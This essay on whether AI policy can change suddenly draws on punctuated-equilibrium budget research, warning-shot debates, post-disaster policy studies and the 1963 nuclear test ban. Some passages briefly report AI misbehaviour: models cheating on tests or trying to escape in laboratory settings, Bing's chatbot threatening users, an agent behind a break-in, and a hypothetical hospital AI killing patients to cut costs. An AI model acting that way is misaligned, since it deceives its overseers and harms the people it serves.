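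Kurtosis measures this shape. To calculate it, one takes each value's distance from the average in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power, and averages the results, which gives extreme values much more weight. Suppose that one programme's budget rises by 10% in fifty years out of a hundred and falls by 10% in the other fifty. Another programme's budget doesn't change in 96 years, rises by 50% in two and falls by 50% in two. Both sets of changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first programme and 25 for the second. The normal curve has a kurtosis of 3.

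Budget researchers often use a related measure, L-kurtosis, which depends less on a few extreme values. A normal curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123. Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, collected 3,581 yearly changes in categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2009, which had an L-kurtosis of 0.571. The figure was 0.454 for mandatory spending such as pensions, which largely follows formulas. It was 0.579 for domestic spending that Congress decides each year and 0.622 for defence. Baumgartner and colleagues cite studies that found distributions of the same general shape in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium.

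Friction also seems to affect how strong the pattern is. Beyer and colleagues describe a study by Jones, Sulkin and Larsen of 15 American data sets, including stock returns, elections, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. Every series had punctuations, and they were more severe where collective action was harder. A comparison of the United States, Belgium and Denmark gave a similar result, and the stage of the policy process mattered more than the country. Congress can hold a hearing far more easily than pass a law, so a rise in hearings on AI is weak evidence that a law will follow soon.

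Fat tails can also come from outside government. Baumgartner and Epp compared disaster relief, whose budget had 26 extreme changes, with Social Security, the federal pension programme, whose budget had none. Hurricane damage varies greatly from year to year, while the number of older Americans changes slowly. Defenders of the friction account usually argue that a government's total workload is the sum of many separate pressures, and that such sums tend towards the normal curve. But those pressures are hard to measure. Baumgartner and Epp knew of no interview or fieldwork studies of which indicators officials use, and they considered this probably the most significant gap in the research.

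Budgets are also limited as evidence about AI because a punctuation need not be a sudden reversal. A huge increase in spending often extends a policy the government already favored. The budget studies don't measure how often policies reverse, either. Baumgartner and Epp counted the top and bottom 5% of changes as punctuations, which fixed the overall rate at about 10% in advance.

One of their results should worry people who are counting on the next presidential election to change AI policy. In presidents' first budgets, 10.12% of changes were punctuations, compared with 10.04% in later ones. New presidents have rarely used their first budget to make a sharp break, though they might act more boldly on regulation than on spending.

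### Hidden preferences

Friction explains why governments respond late to pressure. Timur Kuran's account of revolutions adds a reason why observers fail to see that pressure, which is that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. Each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition that would lead them to join.

Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly angrier and their threshold falls to 1, that person joins the first. Two protesters are enough to bring in the other person with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and soon all ten are protesting.

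Before that small change, an observer would have seen one protester and nine people who seemed content. Asking them wouldn't have helped, since they were hiding what they thought. The ten people couldn't have predicted the protest either, because nobody knew the others' thresholds.

Something like this may have happened among AI executives in September 2026, when Amodei began to call for a slowdown and Altman endorsed the idea. Perhaps both had private doubts that each felt safer voicing once the other had spoken. But the Hugging Face break-in could have changed their minds, or they may have hoped to shape any coming regulation. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart. The claim that most AI developers secretly want to stop is similarly hard to confirm or rule out.

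### How much quiet years prove

People who think AI's course is locked in can point to the years that have passed without a reversal. How strongly this supports their view depends on how often reversals would happen if the course were open. The illustrative calculation below assumes that a reversal is impossible if the course is locked in and has the same chance every year if it is open.

Suppose this chance is 5% a year. Even without lock-in, the probability of ten quiet years would then be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who began with a 50% belief in lock-in should raise it to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.60), or about 63%. If the chance were 30% a year, the probability of ten quiet years would be less than 3%, and they should raise their belief to about 97%. The table also includes four quiet years, roughly the time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the end of 2026.

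| Yearly chance of reversal if the course is open | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief in lock-in after ten quiet years | Belief in lock-in after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 63% | 55% |
| 15% | 20% | 84% | 66% |
| 30% | 3% | 97% | 81% |

The argument therefore depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured for policies of this kind. Famous reversals offer a rough guide. Beyer and colleagues open with the German citizenship law of 1913, which stood until 1999, and with American health care, which Congress restructured in 2010 on a scale it had not attempted since 1965. The nuclear monopoly lasted about twenty years from 1954. These intervals of 86, 45 and 20 years imply yearly chances of a large change of roughly 1%, 2% and 5%. The true rate is probably lower, since a list of famous reversals leaves out policies that never changed.

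A low base rate of reversals supports the claim that AI's course may well be open, but undermines the claim that a reversal is likely soon. If the chance of a reversal is 5% a year, a few quiet years are little evidence of lock-in, but the chance of a reversal within the next three years is only 14%. At 30% a year, the three-year chance would be 66%, but the past few quiet years would then be real evidence of lock-in. Someone who dismisses the quiet years and also expects a reversal soon has to explain why the rate is about to rise. The friction model suggests a reason, because in that model pressure builds up during quiet years, but using it to forecast a reversal would require measuring the pressure before the government responds.

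### From past restraint to AI

Two writers have made the best-known historical case that people can hold back AI. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it too quickly. She pointed out that societies often hold back potentially profitable technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think, and easy to overlook because a technology nobody built leaves little trace.

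These cases are good evidence against the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology. They are weaker evidence that policy can reverse suddenly, because much of this restraint began before a large industry existed to oppose it. For example, scientists and governments restricted human cloning when no company depended on it for revenue. Nuclear power is the most useful of Grace's examples here, because it was an established industry with powerful supporters in government.

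AI policy fits the theory in some ways. AI has a favourable image as the engine of the American stock market and the way to beat China, while critics offer a rival image of it as dangerous. Policy on AI can be made in many venues. The incoming committee leaders who lobbied against a special House panel on AI were defending the kind of jurisdiction that policy monopolies depend on.

AI also differs from a classic policy monopoly, which survives because few outsiders pay attention. Presidents, chief executives and newspapers argue about AI constantly. If the issue has already spread beyond specialists, inattention can't be what keeps policy stable. Other explanations are friction, competition between two strong images of AI, and a president who opposes limits. Baumgartner and colleagues call access to the national agenda a precondition for major change, not a guarantee of it.

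Opponents of limits can also choose their venue. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on European immigration policy, where immigrant-rights groups won in national courts and their opponents then turned to the European Union to weaken those victories. An AI company that lost in a state legislature could likewise ask Congress to overrule the state.

### What the theory cannot foresee

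Punctuated equilibrium theory does not predict when a reversal will come or which way it will go. Baumgartner and colleagues expect some policy to be undergoing a punctuation almost all the time, but they write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Similarly, an insurer may know roughly how many houses will burn down next year but not which ones.

Public attention can strengthen a policy as easily as overturn it, so the direction of change is uncertain. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings rose together in the United States. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Nuclear power gained its monopoly through a wave of public enthusiasm, and the alarm over Sputnik also strengthened an existing policy.

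Scholars have also mostly applied the theory after the fact. They can trace a reversal to a changed image and a new venue, but images change and venues open in many cases where policy does not change. Beyer and colleagues call the literature "still somewhat vague" about what shifts national attention. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that the theory became vaguer as they made it more general, but they consider this a small loss compared with the research the theory has inspired.

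Critics also say that the theory neglects policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and push it when a chance comes. Friction and feedback can explain why a system was ready to change without identifying who changed it. Baumgartner and colleagues can reply that they treat the many American venues as opportunities for such people. Baumgartner and Jones, for example, credit most of the action behind the American tobacco settlement to new legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general.

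The history of nuclear power suggests that entrepreneurs matter, though often not in the way they intend. Benson reports a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that opponents raised against construction permits. Yet hearings with objections about preventing or containing accidents took 11.2 months longer on average. Cohen concluded that the delay came mainly from regulators considering serious safety questions, and that procedural attempts to obstruct the process mostly failed. This suggests that opponents could slow the industry by raising doubts that officials shared, even when most of their formal objections failed.

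## The view that shocks rarely bring the change people hope for

Punctuated equilibrium theory does not predict which way a policy will turn once it starts to move. People who hold the third view accept that policy can move, but they doubt that an alarming event will push it in a useful direction. They expect officials to argue about what happened, fix the narrow fault that caused it, or pass something they already wanted. In AI, the debate is about warning shots, which are events that reveal a far larger danger before it arrives. Some supporters of limits on AI expect a warning shot to bring them the political support they lack.

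### What has to coincide with an alarm

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why many alarms lead to no change in policy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, describes Kingdon's model as three streams that run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should deal with. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals, often long before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly, and policy entrepreneurs try to push their proposal through before it closes.

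An accident directly affects only the problem stream. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that focusing events do not automatically open a policy window. According to Signé, their effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the event's causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. After the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had an alarming problem and a written proposal in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the political conditions for passing it were not in place.

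Nicole Herweg and colleagues later divided Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, legislators take up a proposal that has been linked to a problem. In the decision window, those with votes and vetoes decide whether it becomes law. A shock can open the first window without opening the second, which helps explain why American gun bills often fail after mass shootings.

### Five doubts about warning shots

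In early 2021 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, advised people worried about AI to use Covid-19 as a practice run and push governments to ban gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) reports that after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, governments were nowhere near a global ban, and the American government was still funding risky research. Soares thought a ban should have been much easier to achieve than restraints on AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work and no large industry depended on it.

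Commenters on the post objected that Covid-19 was a single case. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, and the Soviet weapons that the United States paid to secure and dismantle after 1991. Another reported the view that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, which might leave a 10% chance of sensible action on AI. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of those problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to solve AI safety completely, but weaker if the goal is to slow AI down, since governments have often managed to slow things down.

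Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the real danger was bad people and they needed to build a better AI quickly for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world has already had warnings, such as models that cheated on tests or tried to escape in laboratory settings, and responded with "a collective shrug".

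They allow for one kind of exception. After the September 11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to remove its government. Similarly, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use the disaster to push for one.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people must already have a picture of the danger before an event can warn them of it. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it judges that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore says ChatGPT was a true warning shot for her because she knew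 enough about language and computers to see what it implied. Millions of people used it without drawing that conclusion, but she left her job and started the campaign a few months later.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern goes further and says that people conclude, rather than observe, that an event is a warning shot. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Some people saw an early sign of AI turning on humans, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could patch. Nothing terrible had happened, so both readings fitted the facts. Gwern adds that investigators of industrial accidents usually find a long list of earlier near misses, which the people involved had taken as proof that the system was safe.

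Some forecasting research supports Gwern. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it only to about 0.25% if escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. That multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which would take someone who started at 20% to about 38%. The same disaster could therefore alarm one person and leave another almost unmoved, even if both considered it equally strong evidence. The sceptics may also have changed their estimate so little because they trusted governments to respond strongly to such a disaster, making later catastrophe less likely.

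In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, compares people waiting for a shock to the French defence planners of the 1930s. The planners noticed the danger from Germany and hurried to finish the Maginot Line, a row of fortifications along the border, but in 1940 the German army went around it.

He gives several reasons why a useful shock may never come. Safeguards may prevent small harms, so that the first serious misuse is a catastrophe caused by a determined group. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may build up slowly, with slightly fewer openings each year and no month bad enough to cause alarm. If a shock does come, officials may not recognise that AI was involved, since a cyberattack that relied on AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. Or the first big scandal may concern deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings)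 and lead to rules that have little to do with frontier AI.

Leicht thinks that the first wake-up call matters most, because politicians then take sides and write laws that later events will not easily change. His concern about attribution did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI identified the agent. But an attacker who ran a modified open-weight model would have no reason to do the same.

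### The case that an AI disaster would be different

In 2022 the LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argued that Covid-19 is the wrong comparison for an AI disaster. A pandemic looks like a natural event, so the public has nobody obvious to punish. A disaster caused by a large technology company would give voters, journalists and politicians a culprit many of them already disliked. The post predicted that Congress would then impose rules heavy enough to stop most companies from building anything similar. Its main example was Three Mile Island, though American reactor orders had collapsed before that accident.

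The argument about blame is still plausible, because a company is much easier to sue or regulate than a virus. But even this post predicted a messy response, like the one to the September 11 attacks, which brought new agencies, larger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country". One commenter pointed out that limits on nuclear power had barely affected nuclear weapons, and suggested that an AI disaster might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading companies carried on. Others thought that a ban in one country could push research elsewhere or into secrecy.

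People may also blame whoever misused an AI system rather than the company that built it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of a cyber operation autonomously. It argued that companies should keep developing such models because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Many officials would probably find this argument persuasive after an attack, and it would lead them to use more AI.

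### What happened after mass shootings and natural disasters

Famous examples can support almost any view of shocks, so it helps to look at studies that count the cases where nothing changed. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) examined 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 American states between 1990 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as a single incident in which four or more people died, excluding gang crime, other felonies and most family killings. These shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths but received much attention.

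The timing of a mass shooting is close to random, so Luca and colleagues could compare the change in a state that had one with the change in other states over the same period. In simplified form, their model is:

expected number of bills = exp(state effect + year effect + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year + other factors)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. A β of 0.14 multiplies the expected number of bills by e^0.14, or about 1.15, which is roughly the estimated effect. A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in the average state. Each additional death raised the number by a further 2.3%, and shootings with more media coverage had larger effects.

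The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of laws enacted in states with Democratic legislatures, and no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. In Herweg's terms, a shooting opened the agenda window, and the party in power decided what passed through the decision window.

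The study covers only the 37% of laws that two independent readers agreed were tightening or agreed were loosening. Its method cannot detect a national response, because the year effect absorbs any change that affects every state at once. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest effect. Still, the study is good evidence that public horror at an event does not determine which side benefits from it.

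Natural disasters provide a broader test with less partisan conflict. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They then compared this change with the number of natural disasters in the earlier period and with the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected, each measured against the country's own history.

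About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after Nohrstedt and colleagues accounted for national income, starting scores and types of disaster. In Australia, deaths from floods and storms in the earlier period were almost three times the long-term average, while in Canada they were less than half of it. Policy scores in both countries barely changed. Chile was an exception. Its score rose by 0.85 after unusually severe disasters, while Japan's stayed almost flat after similar ones.

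These figures are governments' ratings of their own progress, and a few years may be too short to see a large reform. Floods and storms are also familiar, so another one teaches officials little, whereas the first AI disaster of its kind might teach them a lot. The study is most useful as evidence against a general rule that harm produces reform, because most of the improvement it recorded happened whether or not a country had just suffered a disaster.

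### One accident and several nuclear policies

Countries can respond very differently to the same event, as they did after the Fukushima accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Less than five months earlier, the German parliament had voted to let the country's reactors run an average of 12 years longer than planned. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that extension for three months, and within days the oldest reactors went offline. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

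The reversal was sudden, but Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had grown out of it, and it had passed a phase-out law in 2002. An important state election was also due two weeks after the accident. Fukushima supplied the problem, and the policy and political streams were already in place. The new law largely returned Germany to a course that a previous government had chosen.

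Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, but several other countries did not. Britain kept its plans for new reactors, American regulators licensed two in Georgia in February 2012, and France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. China suspended approvals for new plants but resumed them the following year. Even Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors only for a time and began to restart them in 2015.

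Supporters of nuclear power think Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima was a mistake, because the reactors could have replaced coal. Whether people see a response as the change they hoped for depends on what they wanted before the shock.

### Chernobyl's two treaties and the response to Covid-19

International agreements usually take longer than national laws, but countries agreed on two binding treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident. A reactor at the Soviet plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material spread across Europe. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. One treaty requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other organises help after an accident.

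Five conditions seem to make such an agreement more likely after a shock. The table compares Chernobyl and Covid-19 with a hypothetical AI disaster.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Covid-19 | An AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that can bring countries together | Yes, the International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes, the World Health Organization | No equivalent body |
| A clear cause | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the records and the model used |
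| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Depends on the event |
| Governments whose interests align | Largely | Only in part | Doubtful while the United States and China compete |
| A ready solution | Yes | In part | National bills, but no agreed treaty text |

The International Atomic Energy Agency mattered because both Cold War blocs already belonged to it and trusted its experts, and because its staff could draft a treaty. Creating a new forum would probably have taken much longer. Even the unusually fast negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months, and countries spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

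Covid-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl and produced a slower agreement. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty but adopted the text only in 2025, without the United States. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement and left the rules on sharing pathogens unresolved. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines for themselves, so a joint programme to distribute vaccines fairly fell short. The origin of the virus became part of the rivalry between the United States and China. Scientists cooperated much better than governments did, sharing genetic data and developing vaccines quickly.

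The comparison with Chernobyl is weaker given what the treaties required. They made governments share information and offer help, but did not limit how many reactors a country could build or require it to close unsafe ones. An agreement to stop training more powerful AI would require much more. A treaty requiring governments to report serious AI accidents would be a closer equivalent, and might be achievable after a shock for the same reasons.

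The five conditions are a reasonable checklist but a poor way to make predictions. They come from a few well-known cases, so it is hard to tell which of them are necessary. The condition that interests align is also nearly circular, because countries whose interests align already want to agree. Fukushima complicates the checklist because governments adopted only a non-binding action plan, even though the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency was available to respond. One possible reason is that treaties on notification and assistance already existed, so the accident exposed a less obvious gap in international law.

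### When an alarm speeds up a race

A shock can also lead to harmful changes. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States spent money on education and science, and in 1958 it created NASA, its civilian space agency. Politicians also began to warn of a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles faster than the United States. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, but the United States had already committed itself to a large expansion of its own missile forces.

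When Sputnik showed Americans that a rival had a powerful technology, they concluded they needed more of it. Similarly, if a Chinese AI system carried out a major cyberattack, American officials would probably blame China before they blamed AI, and they might remove limits on American companies. A demonstration of military AI could also attract investment from every government that saw it. In the comments on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one writer thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would bring powerful AI sooner.

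An event is more likely to lead to restraint if people believe the technology itself got out of control and could harm whoever builds it. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to this kind of event than to Sputnik, because an American company's own system caused the damage. But officials might conclude either that such agents are too dangerous to build or that the country needs better ones to defend itself against them.

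### Why an uncertain response is a reason to prepare

Shocks usually disappoint but sometimes succeed, so none of this shows that AI's course is locked in. Germany abandoned nuclear power after Fukushima, and the Chernobyl treaties came into force. People who doubt warning shots often base practical advice on their doubts. *If Anyone Builds It* urges governments to act on the evidence they already have and to prepare for any further warnings. Leicht wants advocates to rely less on shocks and to build broader coalitions. Elmore wants campaigners to explain the danger now, so that people will understand an event if it comes.

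To see why preparation might matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarming AI event has a 10% chance of leading to a useful limit if nobody has prepared and a 25% chance if people have. Over three such events, the chance of at least one useful limit would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³) without preparation and about 58% (1 − 0.75³) with it. If AI's course were locked in, all these chances would be zero. If Leicht is right that the first event matters most, the chances for later events are smaller and preparing for the first becomes more important.

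Governments can create some of the conditions for a useful response before an event. They can set up an institution with technical staff, require companies to keep records that help investigators find the cause of an accident, and draft rules, but they cannot arrange for the event to have a clear lesson or for rivals to trust each other. Preparation can also take years. One commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* said that activists normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare, the American health programme for older people, win the power to negotiate drug prices.

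Every side can prepare for a shock. Christopher Poliquin, who co-wrote the mass-shootings study, told UCLA Anderson Review that gun control advocates had become better organised, and he expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue was in the news. By then more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions. AI companies already have lobbyists, money and proposals, so they may be better prepared for the next alarm than the people who hope it will restrain them.

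## Could rival powers stop together? The nuclear test ban

An alarm can change one country's policy, but a government that fears a rival may refuse to stop unless the rival stops too. The best-known case of enemies stopping together is the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963. They promised to explode no more nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and they kept that promise. But they continued testing underground for almost thirty years, so people cite the treaty on both sides of the argument over whether rivals can halt an arms race.

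### How fallout became a public issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the testers expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders, American servicemen, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

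Fallout then turned up in ordinary food. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium and stores in bones and teeth. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. Late in 1958, scientists and residents in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. They eventually collected about 300,000, and their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born as testing grew.

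Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, organized a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958, with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. Scientists still argue about how much harm low doses of radiation do. A 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

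Campaigners made this worry a political issue. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped persuade Adlai Stevenson to campaign for an end to testing in his losing 1956 presidential run, according to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. A year later Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that this fear served opponents of the arms race better than general warnings of catastrophe had, because the danger was now in the baby's milk.

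President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but his advisers were divided. The commission and senior Pentagon officials thought that tests kept the United States ahead, while the State Department worried about the country's reputation. In August 1958 Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, the commission's former chairman, that its position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

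### The moratorium and its collapse

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. All three nuclear powers hurried through a last round of tests and then stopped for almost three years.

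They kept to this moratorium without a treaty, even after France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. By that spring the negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which would be under a temporary moratorium. They left the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

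Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his own military. Within weeks the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at more than 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

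American opinion had turned before the Soviet tests began. Boyer reports that in late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium. In July 1961, a Gallup poll found that the public favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The two polls used different questions, so the size of the swing is uncertain. But Boyer found that opposition to testing shrank whenever relations with the Soviet Union worsened and grew again when they improved. People afraid of nuclear war could want fewer tests or more, depending on whether they were thinking about fallout or Soviet missiles.

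### Why the ban left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air sends radioactive debris across borders, where a rival's aircraft can collect it. Instruments can also pick up the sound and the burst of radio waves. A deep underground explosion usually produces only a tremor, and in 1963 scientists often couldn't tell a small explosion from an earthquake without inspecting the site.

The United States therefore demanded inspections on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford report that its standard figure in the early 1960s was 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. If inspectors chose at random, one secret test would have a 20% chance of being inspected, and a series of five would have a 67% chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.8⁵). With three inspections a year, which the Soviet Union sometimes offered, the chance for five tests would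 be about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). The actual chances would be higher, since inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and could use intelligence reports.

The American demand also rested partly on a mistake. In early 1959 the White House's science advisers announced that more earthquakes resembled nuclear tests than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force office that produced this finding had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the numbers, but the American work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error.

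Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union had far fewer usable nuclear weapons than it claimed, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Americans wanted inspections partly to see inside a closed society. Each government therefore had good reason to suspect the other's motives, even when both sincerely wanted a ban.

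By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. But agreeing on a number might not have been enough, because the two sides had also failed to agree on how inspections would work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed giving up tests of any kind. That March, Senator Frank Church, a Democrat, said the Senate probably wouldn't ratify a test ban treaty that year, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*.

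A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested one in January 1959, and Eisenhower offered a version of it that April. Britain and the United States offered it again in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time and insisted on a complete ban. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, also objected that countries without nuclear weapons could use underground tests to develop them.

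### From the missile crisis to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for several days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Both leaders afterwards wanted to reduce the danger, but they still disagreed over inspections. Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept two to four a year, persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

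Cousins became a go-between. In December 1962 he took Khrushchev a message from Kennedy. They met again in April 1963, and after six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech that would change the mood. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban, announced talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech.

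On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and water, after rejecting one that spring. The negotiators met on 15 July and had a text ten days later. The Soviet position changed within weeks, but a limited ban had been available for four years.

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives Cousins much of the credit. He quotes Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that the April meeting "helped to make history". But Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956, so Cousins probably had more influence on when and how Kennedy acted than on what he wanted.

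Both sides also had motives besides fear of war. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was about to build a bomb, and he instructed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to explore joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints, but he was in a bitter quarrel with Beijing, and Harriman thought he wanted the treaty to isolate China. A treaty could therefore help each side against China. The Americans also believed they had the better weapons. The physicist Hans Bethe had advised the White House in 1958 that a halt would leave the United States with important technical advantages.

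### Winning over the public and the Senate

A Harris poll published on 8 July 1963, a week before the Moscow talks, found that 73% of Americans favoured a test ban agreement, 17% opposed one and 10% were unsure. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47% approved outright and 26% attached conditions. Inspections were the condition for 11% of respondents, and another 11% insisted that the Soviet Union keep its word. Only 10% of respondents named less fallout as their reason, about as many as named a lower risk of atomic war. Very few Americans wanted their country to stop alone, and 82% in the same poll approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet Union had done so.

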